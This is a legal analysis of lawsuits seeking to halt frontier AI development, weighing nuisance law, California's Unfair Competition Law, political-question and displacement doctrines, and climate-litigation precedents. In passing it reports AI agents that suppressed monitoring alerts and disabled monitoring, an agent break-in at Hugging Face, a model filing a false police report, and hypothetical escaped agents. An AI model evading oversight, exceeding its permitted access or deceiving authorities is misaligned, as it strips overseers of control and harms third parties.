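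California's Supreme Court has been cautious about harms that people merely fear. In *San Diego Gas & Electric v. Superior Court* (1996), a family complained that power lines beside their home exposed them to electromagnetic fields. The court rejected their nuisance claim, largely because the state's utilities regulator had found no good evidence that the fields were dangerous. AI developers have no such finding from a regulator to rely on, and their own executives say the danger is real.

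Plaintiffs have an easier task if they ask the court to prevent a repeat of something that has already happened. Hindustan Times reported that the nonprofits rely on past incidents as well as future harm. The 80 incidents that Bonta cites come from OpenAI's own count of the times it lost control of its agents during testing, and not all of them were necessarily cyberattacks. In October, OpenAI also reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That record would support an order for better containment much more easily than one for a freeze.

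### The lead paint case

Modern plaintiffs have tried to use nuisance law against makers of dangerous products, with their most important success in California. Ten cities and counties there sued over old lead paint in homes, which poisons children when it crumbles into dust. The trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing the hazard, and the California Court of Appeal ruled against them in *The People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company et al* (2017).

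The companies had sold the paint legally, but a court can call a product a public nuisance even if no statute has banned it, as Justia's *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (2017) notes. The plaintiffs still had to prove that each company knew of the danger and had actively promoted the paint for use indoors. Making and selling it, or failing to warn about it, would not have been enough. In 1900, an internal Sherwin-Williams publication described white lead as a "deadly cumulative poison", and the company kept selling lead paint until 1972.

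The paint companies objected that nobody in the early twentieth century knew how household dust carried lead into children, or how little lead could hurt them. The court answered that the companies only had to know of a serious risk, not exactly how it would cause harm. Plaintiffs could use that answer against a developer who says nobody can describe how a future model would escape and cause a disaster. They would still have to show that the developer knew the risk was serious, and executives' public warnings are better evidence of that than any evidence from the paint companies.

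The judge had to reduce the fund because the evidence did not show that the companies' promotion had put lead paint into homes built after 1950. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, about 19 years after the suit began.

Zeman (2017), in *Lead Paint As A Public Nuisance In California*, observed that the ruling departed from appeal court decisions in every other jurisdiction that had considered the issue. Neltner (2017) noted in a later update to *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals* that California's Supreme Court declined to review the ruling. Trial judges in San Francisco must therefore follow it unless another appeal court disagrees, but the state Supreme Court has not said whether it was right.

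### The opioid cases

In Oklahoma, a trial judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards treating and preventing opioid addiction, although it had sold only 3% of the state's prescription opioids. The state sought more, about $9.3 billion, but the Supreme Court of Oklahoma ruled for the company in *State ex rel. Attorney General of Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021).

The justices distinguished a public right, such as the right to clean water or an open road, from private injuries to many patients. They also thought Johnson & Johnson could not end the nuisance, because it lost control of its drugs after selling them. They reasoned that if they allowed the claim, a manufacturer might be liable indefinitely for products it had sold decades earlier, and fast-food companies might be sued over obesity. They wanted to keep nuisance law for local problems and leave policy to elected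 officials. The vote was five to one, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2021). Justice James Edmondson, the lone dissenter, thought the others had read the state's nuisance statute too narrowly.

In 2024, the Ohio Supreme Court also ruled against opioid plaintiffs, but on narrower grounds. Two counties had won about $650 million from the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart. The justices held that Ohio's legislature had abolished public nuisance claims over products when it amended the state's product liability statute. California has no such law, so the Ohio ruling would be of little use to a judge there.

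### Which cases does AI development resemble?

A company that trains and tests a model on its own computers has not sold anything, unlike a paint maker or a drug company. Unless it has lost control of the model, it can end the danger by changing what it does. Two of the Oklahoma justices' objections, that a seller no longer controls its product and that it could face endless liability for old sales, therefore hardly apply. Keeping explosives in a city is a closer comparison, and the justices included that example in their history of public nuisance.

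It is less clear whether a break-in violates a public right. Hugging Face is a private company, and most machines on the internet are privately owned. On the Oklahoma view, hacking a thousand companies would cause many private injuries but would not violate a public right. An agent that shut down a city's water supply would create a more traditional public nuisance. California's judges take a broader view. In *ConAgra*, the court recognised a public right to housing that does not poison children, even though each child lived in a private home. Recognising a public right to computer networks that AI agents do not attack would be a modest extension of that reasoning.

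Misuse by customers is harder to fit into nuisance law. In *City of Chicago v. Beretta* (2004), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected claims against gun makers, partly because it reasoned that a public right to be free from other people's crimes would also make brewers liable for drunk drivers. A developer whose model helped a terrorist design a pathogen would rely on that reasoning. *ConAgra* would not help the plaintiff much, because the paint companies had promoted the use that caused the harm, and AI companies do not promote their models for making bioweapons. Released models are therefore closer to the opioid cases. The main difference is that a drug maker cannot take back pills it has sold, while a company that serves its model over the internet can cut off a dangerous user.

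The trial judge in the lead paint case cleared another company, ARCO, mainly because little evidence connected its predecessors to the ten cities and counties. Google, Meta and SpaceX could cite that part of the ruling, because the specific incidents at the start of the nonprofits' complaint involve only OpenAI and Anthropic. In one, an Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

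Even *ConAgra* is a limited precedent for a freeze. The paint companies had to pay to clean up a product that had been in people's homes for decades, and the court did not have to stop anyone from developing a new product.

### How the UCL borrows other laws

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Courts borrow other laws to decide what is unlawful, so violating one of those laws also violates the UCL. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a case about shops that sold cigarettes to children, the California Supreme Court held that courts can borrow even a law that gives private parties no right to sue. Nuisance is easy to borrow because the Civil Code defines it and the Penal Code makes it a crime.

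Developers would object that the nonprofits are evading the special-injury rule. The nonprofits have a good answer in *Stop Youth Addiction*. But the developers could cite *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), in which the same court warned a year later that plaintiffs cannot use the UCL to get around an absolute bar to relief.

The nonprofits also invoke state policies in favour of safe frontier AI and against unauthorised access to computers, according to Athrappully (2026). SB 53, California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, has its own enforcement rules, which a later section covers. The computer crime law poses a different problem for the nonprofits because it punishes people who knowingly break in, and OpenAI says it did not learn of the attack on Hugging Face until days later. The nonprofits also cite California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy, which removes a defence but does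 not prove what the developer knew.

"Unfair" is a vaguer term. Some California courts weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, much as they do in nuisance cases, while others require the plaintiff to tie the claim to a policy in existing law. The nonprofits have prepared for the stricter approach by naming particular policies. A fraud claim would suit them less well because they base much of their case on executives' frank descriptions of the danger, although Bonta can allege that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards.

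### Who may sue, and for what

Until 2004, almost anyone could sue under the UCL on the public's behalf. That year, voters approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. The nonprofits hope to meet this requirement by showing that they diverted resources.

They rely on *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association, which represents doctors, spent roughly 200 staff hours responding to Aetna's policy on referrals to out-of-network doctors. The California Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission. Money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count. The US Supreme Court applied a stricter rule the next year in the abortion drug case, but that ruling concerned federal standing and did not change the meaning of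 the California statute.

The nonprofits say they have to respond to nearly daily crises, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*. Public Citizen, which has campaigned on many subjects for decades, could support this claim by naming projects it put aside. A group that exists to campaign about AI would find that harder, because it would probably have spent its money on AI anyway.

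The spending must also be a response to the practices in the complaint. In *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, a press release reprinted by Orlando Advocate, the head of Heat Initiative spoke of chatbots that push children towards suicide and AI tools that produce sexual images of them. Money spent on those problems has little to do with training stronger models. But a demurrer does not test the facts, so the developers may have to wait for discovery to challenge the accounts of the spending.

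A private plaintiff who wins under the UCL can get an injunction or restitution, meaning the return of money the defendant wrongly took, but not damages. The nonprofits want only an injunction. The statute helps them because it lets a court restrain anyone who "proposes to engage" in a forbidden practice, which is wording well suited to a claim about a model that does not exist yet.

Public prosecutors can also seek civil penalties, and Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting every customer OpenAI allegedly misled would produce a much larger figure, but the injunction will probably still matter more than the penalties.

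### When judges decline to act as regulators

A court may still refuse to grant an order to a plaintiff who proves all of this. UCL remedies are discretionary, and California judges have withheld them when granting relief would have meant regulating a complicated industry. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), an insurer had paid a middleman to arrange patients' care, and the middleman went bankrupt owing money to a hospital district. The district argued that the insurer's payment system was unfair. The Court of Appeal declined to intervene because it would have had to decide how health care companies should share financial risk, which it thought lawmakers and regulators were better placed to do. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), another appeal court refused to decide whether nursing homes had enough staff, since a state department already enforced the staffing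 rules.

Developers will argue that a court should clearly refuse the order the nonprofits want. It would forbid models more capable than each company's best on 12 November 2026, and would forbid AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable AI on their own (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). A judge would have to choose a test of capability, then supervise how five companies use AI in their laboratories. Hetzscholdt finds the nonprofits' evidence of control problems persuasive but thinks the case for this injunction is considerably harder to make.

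One of the plaintiffs may have strengthened the developers' argument. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, said that a pause would require government inspections and the authority to halt prohibited work, UA.News reports. His organisation has also called on the new Congress to begin with a freeze, and says the courts need to protect the public in the meantime. That position is reasonable, but a judge may notice that a court has no inspectorate to carry out such inspections.

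The doctrine has limits. In *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2010), the Court of Appeal let a UCL claim proceed because the judge only had to decide whether refusing to cover certain autism treatments broke a statute, which is ordinary work for a court. The nonprofits can argue that applying the Civil Code's definition of a nuisance is the same kind of work. They can also cite *ConAgra*, in which the court rejected the paint companies' objection that the judgment violated the separation of powers.

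The plaintiffs' best reply is that when courts abstain, they usually leave the problem to an agency that is already dealing with it, and no agency licenses frontier models. The developers could point to the accord on AI standards that President Trump and industry leaders signed in September. But the accord is voluntary, and a company's promise to use outside evaluators is much weaker than a regulator's power to require them.

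California's Supreme Court has said little about this kind of abstention. In a related case, *Farmers Insurance Exchange v. Superior Court* (1992), the attorney general sued insurers under the UCL over discounts for good drivers. The court had the trial judge pause the case so the state's insurance commissioner could consider the issue first. A judge hearing an AI case has no equivalent commissioner to consult, so the choice is closer to one between deciding the case and refusing to.

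The nonprofits could give a judge less reason to refuse by proposing a smaller order as an alternative, such as a ban on testing dangerous models on any machine with a route to the internet. A judge could enforce that order without deciding how capable AI should become, but the companies could still build the models that the nonprofits sued to stop.

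## When do US courts leave a question to elected government?

California judges who withhold relief under the Unfair Competition Law follow a wider American practice of leaving some disputes to elected officials. A judge needs a legal doctrine to justify doing this, and cannot refuse a case merely because it is important or technical. Under the political question doctrine, federal courts may not decide matters that the Constitution commits to Congress or the president, or that lack workable legal standards. Under displacement, a federal statute replaces judge-made federal law on the same subject. Defendants have raised both doctrines against climate suits, which are the closest American precedents for a claim that ordinary business activity endangers everyone.

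### Why judges hold back

One objection to a federal court order stopping AI research is that it would let one unelected judge with life tenure settle a national dispute. The objection is weaker in the state suits, because voters in Florida and California elect their attorneys general and trial judges. But a halt would also affect people in other states, who don't vote for any of these officials.

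Judges also know little about AI. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, points out that courts set the standard of care only after people have been hurt, and that the judges and jurors who set it are not experts. That matters more for a complex technology that changes quickly than for speed limits. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, wrote in an exchange with readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that society should not entrust such technical decisions to "random judges and juries".

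The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that courts are badly suited to disputes whose outcome affects many people in complicated ways. He compared these disputes to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. A freeze on AI models would affect patients waiting for new medicines, companies building data centres and workers whom AI might replace. None of them is a party to the nonprofits' suit. They could ask to file briefs, but a legislature is much better equipped to bargain with them.

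Lack of expertise is the weakest of these reasons to refuse a case. Juries regularly decide whether a drug caused an illness or an engine was badly designed, with the help of expert witnesses whom the other side can cross-examine. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, notes that courts adjusted tort law for the internet without replacing it, and sees no evidence that they cannot do the same for AI. But the comparison works better for accidents than for forecasts. An expert on a plane crash can examine the wreckage, while nobody can test a method of predicting human extinction against past cases. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges must exclude expert evidence based on an unreliable method, and one thing they consider is whether anyone has tested it.

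Ball has also defended the courts. In Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, he discussed the suit over Adam Raine's death, in which a central issue was sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. He observed that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the leading American state bills had mentioned it. In his view, policymakers speculate about future dangers while courts deal with harm that has happened. But he noted that the injunction Raine's parents wanted, which ran from age checks to quarterly audits, "amounts to public policy". His defence is convincing for chatbot deaths, but it does not help a plaintiff who fears a future catastrophe, because the judge would be speculating too.

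Refusing to decide also has consequences. One reader of Hyperdimensional replied to Ball that when a careless developer injures a stranger, somebody has to bear the loss, and leaving it with the victim is also a policy choice. R. Henry Weaver and Douglas Kysar go further in *Courting Disaster* (2017), an article about climate litigation, arguing that judges should confront catastrophic claims on the merits instead of using threshold doctrines to avoid them, because avoidance damages the law's authority. This is a good reason to hear an AI case but a much weaker reason to order a halt, since a judge who examines the evidence and rules for the developer has also confronted the claim.

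Legislatures can also correct the courts. In another essay for Hyperdimensional, Ball complained that judges, juries and scholars built modern tort liability largely without votes, and that only a statute can undo a bad ruling. When a New York judge held in May 1995 that the online service Prodigy could be liable for what its users posted, Congress changed the rule by statute the following February. Congress can even lift an injunction. In 1852 the Supreme Court ordered a company to raise or remove its bridge at Wheeling because it obstructed steamboats on the Ohio River. Congress declared the bridge lawful that year, and in *Pennsylvania v. Wheeling and Belmont Bridge* (1856) the justices accepted that their order no longer applied.

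Congress could do the same for AI developers if a judge mistakenly halted their work, although they would not get back the lost months. But if a judge mistakenly refused to halt the work, nobody could correct that after a catastrophe.

### The political question doctrine

The leading case is *Baker v. Carr* (1962). Tennessee had not redrawn its legislative districts since 1901, so voters in growing cities had far less say than rural voters. The Supreme Court held that federal judges could hear the voters' complaint. Justice William Brennan listed six features that can make a case a political question, and the table applies them to the freeze the nonprofits want. For comparison, the last column applies them to a damages claim by a company whose computers an AI agent has broken into.

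| *Baker* factor | Freeze on stronger models | Damages for a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The Constitution commits the issue to Congress or the president | Weak: Congress may regulate interstate commerce, but courts hear many suits about it | Absent |
| Courts lack a workable legal standard | Strong: no law fixes a safe level of capability | Weak: the standard is reasonable care |
| The judge would first have to make a policy choice | Strong: the judge would have to weigh AI's benefits against its dangers for everyone | Weak |
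| A ruling would show disrespect for another branch | Moderate: the administration opposes large-scale regulation, but Congress has not enacted that view | Absent |
| There is an unusual need to follow a political decision already made | Weak, unless officials say that national defence depends on the models | Absent |
| Different branches could embarrass the country by taking different positions | Moderate: a halt could undercut the president in talks with other countries | Absent |

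Developers would argue mainly that courts lack workable standards for these claims and would have to make policy choices to decide them. Their best recent precedent is *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held, five to four, that federal courts cannot decide whether a state has drawn its districts too favourably to one party. The majority saw no neutral way to decide how much favouritism was too much. Developers could argue that courts also have no neutral way to decide how capable an AI model may become.

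Plaintiffs would answer that the law already has a standard, reasonableness, which judges have applied to dangerous activities for centuries. That is a good answer if the question is whether a company tested its models carelessly, but less convincing if the judge has to choose the level of capability at which all development must stop. Florida's proposed order avoids part of the problem by leaving approval of new models to an independent third party, but the judge would still have to decide who qualifies and what they should look for. Responding to Florida's motion, OpenAI said that governments have an important role in setting safety standards, according to WLRN. A lawyer could easily turn this into an argument about policy choices.

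The Supreme Court has also warned judges not to use the doctrine too freely. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), it let a court decide whether an American born in Jerusalem could have "Israel" on his passport, although the question was diplomatically sensitive. Chief Justice John Roberts called the doctrine a narrow exception to the duty to decide cases, and he mentioned only the first two *Baker* factors. If only those two matter, a freeze raises one serious problem, the lack of a standard.

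*Baker* does not bind state courts, where the main AI suits are pending. State constitutions have their own separation-of-powers rules, and state judges often borrow from the federal list but can apply it less strictly.

### OpenAI's argument in *Hunt*

OpenAI raised the doctrine in 2025 against Tamlyn Hunt, the Hawaii campaigner whose case failed on standing before the judge reached this argument. In June the company said the court could not resolve Hunt's grievances without "subjectively balancing competing society-wide policy interests" (MLex, *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments*, 2025). In August it added that the doctrine bars claims resting on "policy choices and value determinations" (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments*, 2025).

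This was a strong argument against Hunt's case, because a judge would have had to decide how much economic and cultural disruption Hawaii should accept in return for the benefits of ChatGPT. It would be much weaker against a claim by a family whose relative died when an AI agent disabled a hospital.

Hunt answered in Scientific American that he did not want to leave such decisions to "this president or this Congress". Many people would sympathise, but in court that comes close to conceding OpenAI's point, because distrust of elected officials is a reason to vote against them. His legal arguments were better. He said Hawaii's courts already had the legal framework for the case (MLex, *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied*, 2025). He also argued that Congress had left AI regulation to the states after the Senate removed a proposed ten-year moratorium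 on state rules from a budget bill (MLex, *Attorney alleging OpenAI abandoned safety efforts says US states can regulate AI*, 2025). OpenAI replied that this argument lacked merit. The Senate's vote does not authorise judges to regulate AI, but it makes it harder to claim that a ruling under state law would show disrespect for Congress.

The strongest reply to OpenAI is that a tort suit between private parties is ordinary work for a court, however controversial the subject. Federal judges have disagreed about this in climate cases. In 2005 a trial judge in New York dismissed a suit against power companies as a political question, and in 2007 a judge in San Francisco dismissed California's suit against car makers on the same ground. But in 2009 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived the New York case. It reasoned that courts had decided nuisance disputes over pollution for more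 than a century, and that the plaintiffs wanted a ruling on particular companies, not a national climate policy.

Private tort suits can still raise political questions when the government is closely involved. Judge Otake's ruling in *Hunt* cites *Corrie v. Caterpillar* (2007), in which families sued Caterpillar because the Israeli army had used its bulldozers to demolish homes. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed the case because the United States had paid for the bulldozers, so the court would have had to question American foreign policy to rule against Caterpillar. A developer could use *Corrie* to defend a model it built for the Pentagon, but the case would be of little help with a commercial chatbot.

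### How a federal statute can replace the claim

The New York power case reached the Supreme Court as *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011). Eight states, New York City and three land trusts had originally sued four private power companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority. They relied on federal common law, the limited body of federal law that judges make. They asked the court to cap the defendants' carbon dioxide emissions and lower the cap every year for at least a decade. The justices split four to four on whether the courts could hear the case, which left the Second Circuit's ruling on that point in place but set no national precedent.

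All eight justices then agreed that the claim failed. Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency power to regulate these emissions under the Clean Air Act, and that displaced any federal common law claim, even though the agency had not yet set limits for existing power plants. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the agency was better equipped to set limits than judges, who cannot commission scientific studies or invite public comment on a proposed rule. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit extended the ruling to damages when it rejected a claim by the Alaskan village of Kivalina for the cost of moving away from its eroding coast.

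AI developers cannot yet make the same argument because no federal statute gives an agency comparable power over frontier models. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework in which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office, would oversee frontier safety, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). If Congress gave the office power to regulate the danger, the statute could displace a federal common law claim as soon as it took effect, even if the office never issued a rule.

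The plaintiffs in the main AI cases rely on state law, which displacement does not affect. A federal statute must preempt state law to override it, and courts generally require clearer evidence that Congress intended preemption than they require for displacement.

### *Juliana* and the limits of a court's power

In 2015, 21 young people sued the federal government in Oregon for promoting fossil fuels. They argued that the Constitution protects their right to a climate capable of sustaining human life, and they wanted a judge to order a national plan to reduce emissions. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit accepted that climate change was injuring some of them and that they had enough evidence of the government's contribution for a trial. It still dismissed the case, two to one, because it thought no court had the power to order or supervise the plan. Judge Josephine Staton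 dissented, comparing the government to one that shuts down a country's only defences while an asteroid heads for Earth.

The plaintiffs rewrote their complaint to focus on seeking a declaration that the government had violated their rights. A trial judge let them continue, but the Ninth Circuit ordered her to dismiss the case in 2024. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2025, almost ten years after it began, and it never went to trial.

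*Juliana* is a serious obstacle to suing the federal government for failing to control AI, but less of an obstacle to suing a developer. Judges find it easier to tell a company to stop doing something than to make a government design a policy. A model also cannot escape if nobody trains it, whereas the Ninth Circuit thought ending federal support for fossil fuels would not by itself stop climate change. But the halt the nonprofits seek has no fixed end, and deciding when to lift it could involve a judge in the kind of long supervision the Ninth Circuit refused.

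State courts can be more receptive. In *Held v. Montana* (2024), Montana's Supreme Court ruled for another group of young people after a full trial, and struck down a law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases when reviewing projects. Those plaintiffs relied on the state constitution's explicit right to a clean and healthful environment, and no state constitution contains a comparable right to safe AI.

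### What *Suncor* could mean for AI claims

The US Supreme Court is now considering whether plaintiffs can use state tort law against a danger that crosses borders. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy in state court in 2018 for damages caused by climate change. They allege that the companies increased demand for fossil fuels by misrepresenting what their products do to the climate, according to National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County*. Colorado's Supreme Court let the case proceed in May 2025 without deciding whether the claims would succeed. Two justices dissented, partly because they thought the federal government's control of foreign affairs barred the international part of the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

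In 2026, Maryland's top court instead dismissed three similar suits. Justice Brynja Booth wrote that creative pleading could not disguise an attempt to regulate global conduct under state law, according to National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder Brings Future of State Climate Litigation Before Supreme Court*. Developers would want to cite her opinion against Florida, whose motion would control AI research far outside the state.

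The US Supreme Court heard argument in *Suncor* on 5 October 2026. The case was still undecided on 20 November (Andrée, Christensen and Paul 2026, *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*), and a ruling will probably not come before spring 2027. The result is hard to predict, and Ford (2026, *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*) considered it an open question after the argument. Justice Samuel Alito is not taking part, so the other eight justices could split evenly.

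The court may also decide that the case came too early. It can generally review only final judgments from state courts, and Boulder's suit has not reached trial. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson asked why the justices should not wait until the state courts had finished with the companies' other federal arguments, according to KSUT's *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder* (2026). If a majority decides to wait, Boulder's suit will go back to Colorado and state-law AI claims will be no worse off. Developers would also find it harder to get quick Supreme Court review when a state judge refuses to dismiss a case, so plaintiffs would have a better chance of reaching discovery. A four-to-four tie on the merits would also leave the Colorado ruling standing but set no national precedent.

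A clear win for Boulder would help some AI plaintiffs much more than others. Boulder says it wants compensation for harm in Colorado and is not trying to regulate emissions elsewhere. Someone injured by an AI agent could make the same argument, and so could a state that accuses a developer of misleading its residents. The nonprofits could not, because they openly want to control what the companies do. They would have to rely on California's authority over companies based there.

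If the oil companies win, the effect on AI cases will depend on the court's reasoning. According to Mondaq's *Climate Change and State Authority*, the companies argue that climate claims belong to federal common law, which the Clean Air Act has displaced. Alternatively, they argue that the Act itself limits state claims over pollution from other states. A ruling based only on the Act would barely affect AI cases because Congress has passed nothing similar for frontier models. A ruling that such disputes are inherently federal would be much worse for plaintiffs. AI developers would argue that AI risk also crosses state borders, so state tort law cannot govern it even where Congress has passed no law.

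The justices might also distinguish between the state where a danger starts and the state where it causes harm. In *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), Vermont landowners sued a New York paper mill for polluting Lake Champlain. The Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act barred them from using Vermont's nuisance law against the mill but allowed a claim under New York's. If the court turned this into a general constitutional rule, Florida would have trouble using its own law against research in San Francisco. California would have a stronger position because most of the developers are based there, although the developers might reply that they train many of their models in data centres in other states. The Constitutional Accountability Center, which supports Boulder's side, says the court has never held that the Constitution prevents a state from providing remedies for local injuries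 caused by interstate pollution.

A ruling based on foreign affairs would do the most damage. Neither question before the court explicitly mentions foreign affairs, but the companies raised the issue and the justices may consider it. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case*, warns that such a ruling could reach far beyond climate litigation. If states cannot use tort law when a problem is global and the president is dealing with it abroad, developers have an obvious defence against a freeze. That defence would be weaker against a claim for a specific injury. If a hospital in Tampa loses its records to a runaway agent, the harm is local even if the technology is the subject of diplomacy.

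*Suncor* may affect AI suits even before the Supreme Court decides it. A New Jersey appeals court and a federal judge in Washington state paused climate cases because of it, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future of Climate*. An AI developer could ask for a similar pause. Plaintiffs who believe disaster may be only months away would have good reason to oppose the request, and they could point out that an AI case does not involve the Clean Air Act.

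### When Washington sues to stop a state

On 30 April 2025, the Trump administration's Justice Department sued Hawaii to stop the state from filing a climate suit it had announced against oil companies. The department claimed that Hawaii's suit would raise energy costs across the country, undermine federal regulation and interfere with foreign policy, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026). Hawaii filed its suit the next day.

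According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss* (2026), the state responded that the federal government had suffered no concrete injury and that Hawaii's conduct had not caused any harm to it. The state also argued that the court should stay out under *Younger v. Harris*, a 1971 decision that discourages federal judges from interfering with certain state proceedings. On 15 April 2026 the judge ruled for the state and dismissed the case with prejudice, so the Justice Department cannot file the same claim again. A federal court had dismissed a similar suit against Michigan about three months earlier, according to the Office of the Governor of Hawaii's *State of Hawaiʻi Prevails* (2026).

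These rulings would help Florida or California if the federal government tried to stop their suits against OpenAI. A state that asks its own courts to apply its own law has not yet imposed anything, and the defendant can raise every federal objection in state court. The administration would do better to support the developers in those suits, as it has supported the oil companies in *Suncor*.

Federal judges have been less protective of state statutes. Andrée and colleagues report that two district courts recently struck down New York's climate superfund law, which would have charged fossil fuel companies for the cost of adapting to climate change. A later section covers preemption of state AI laws, but the Justice Department might also challenge them under the dormant commerce clause, the rule that states may not unduly burden interstate trade even when Congress has been silent. According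 to Notice & Comment, a legal blog, such a suit raises a question about how the president and Congress share power, which a private company's suit would not. A president who sues under this rule may be claiming authority that belongs to Congress.

### National security and China

Developers can also argue that a halt would weaken the United States against China, and they would have official support. A January 2025 executive order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI. Lehane (2025) quoted the order at the start of OpenAI's policy proposals to the White House, which the company presented as a way to counter China (The Washington Times, 2025). In June 2026 the White House put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks of frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE.

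Judges give weight to military needs, especially when considering an injunction. Environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar during training off California because it could harm whales. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted the limits the Navy had challenged, largely because senior officers had explained why realistic training mattered. If the Pentagon told a San Francisco judge that it needed the next generation of AI models for defence, the judge would probably take that very seriously.

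But the Navy was defending its own training, and its officers gave specific reasons. A company developing a commercial chatbot cannot claim the same deference just by citing China. Courts can also still decide a dispute when one side invokes national security. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, although he said the Korean War effort depended on them.

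National security could also become an argument for restraining developers. In June 2026 the government briefly barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, treating the model as too sensitive for them, an episode that the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls chaotic. A stolen or uncontrolled model could help an adversary more than a delay in American research would. If the National Security Agency concluded that a model was unsafe to develop, judges inclined to defer to the government would have a reason to grant an injunction, though the plaintiffs might never see the agency's evaluation.

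## How have top courts in other countries treated climate duty-of-care claims?

The Ninth Circuit dismissed *Juliana* in January 2020 because it thought no court could order a national plan to cut emissions. Four weeks earlier, the Dutch Supreme Court had upheld an order requiring the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least a quarter. Since then, Germany's constitutional court and the European Court of Human Rights have ruled against governments whose climate plans were inadequate, while Australian judges have held that their government owes no duty of care over climate change. Claims against companies have mostly failed, but some judges who rejected them accepted that a company could owe such a duty.

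### How far climate change resembles AI risk

No court appears to have decided whether anyone owes a duty of care over catastrophic AI risk, so climate cases are the closest guide. In both kinds of case, plaintiffs fear harm that would fall on almost everyone, mostly in the future, and ask judges to restrain activities that governments allow and many people value. Defendants can reply that stopping them would achieve little because others would continue the same activities.

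Causation is easier to prove for AI than for climate change. Greenhouse gases come from millions of sources over many decades, and no single company emits more than a small share. Few companies train frontier models, so if a model escaped and did serious damage, investigators could probably trace it to its developer.

The danger from AI is much harder to prove than the danger from climate change. Governments generally accept climate science in court, whereas people who build AI disagree widely about how likely a disaster is. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic among five firms sued over AI control claims*, Amodei's estimate was 25% and an Anthropic researcher later put the risk of human extinction at 10%, though the two figures describe different events.

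Climate damage also grows with every tonne of greenhouse gas, so a judge can order a partial cut in emissions and expect a partial benefit. A partial slowdown in AI development may not reduce risk in the same way. Slowing development by a quarter might give safety researchers the time they need, or only delay the same disaster by a few months.

### The Dutch order to cut emissions

Urgenda, an environmental foundation, wanted Dutch emissions cut to 40%, or at least 25%, below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. In 2015 a trial court in The Hague ordered the 25% cut, relying on the duty of care in Dutch negligence law. The Court of Appeal upheld the order in 2018 but relied on the European Convention on Human Rights instead. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands agreed in *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), basing the duty on Article 2 of the Convention, which protects life, and Article 8, which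 protects private and family life.

Under these articles, a government must take suitable measures against a known "real and immediate risk". The Dutch government argued that climate change was too global and unspecific to qualify. The judges answered that "immediate" means the risk directly threatens people, even if it will take decades to materialise. They cited an earlier European case about pollution that might not appear for 20 to 50 years. Urgenda did not have to identify the future victims, because the articles protect the population as a whole. It also did not have to show that the harm would probably happen, since a sufficiently genuine possibility was enough.

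That test would be far more favorable than the American rules to a plaintiff who fears an AI catastrophe. Hunt lost in Hawaii because his injuries were not "certainly impending" and because he shared them with everyone else in the state. Neither fact would necessarily have defeated his claim under *Urgenda*.

The government also argued that Dutch emissions were too small to affect the world's temperature. The judges replied that each country must do its part, because otherwise any country could escape responsibility by pointing to the others. The Netherlands' part in preventing an AI disaster is less obvious, since the leading developers are American and Chinese. It might be to control exports by ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced AI chips. But export controls are foreign policy, which Dutch judges would be reluctant to direct.

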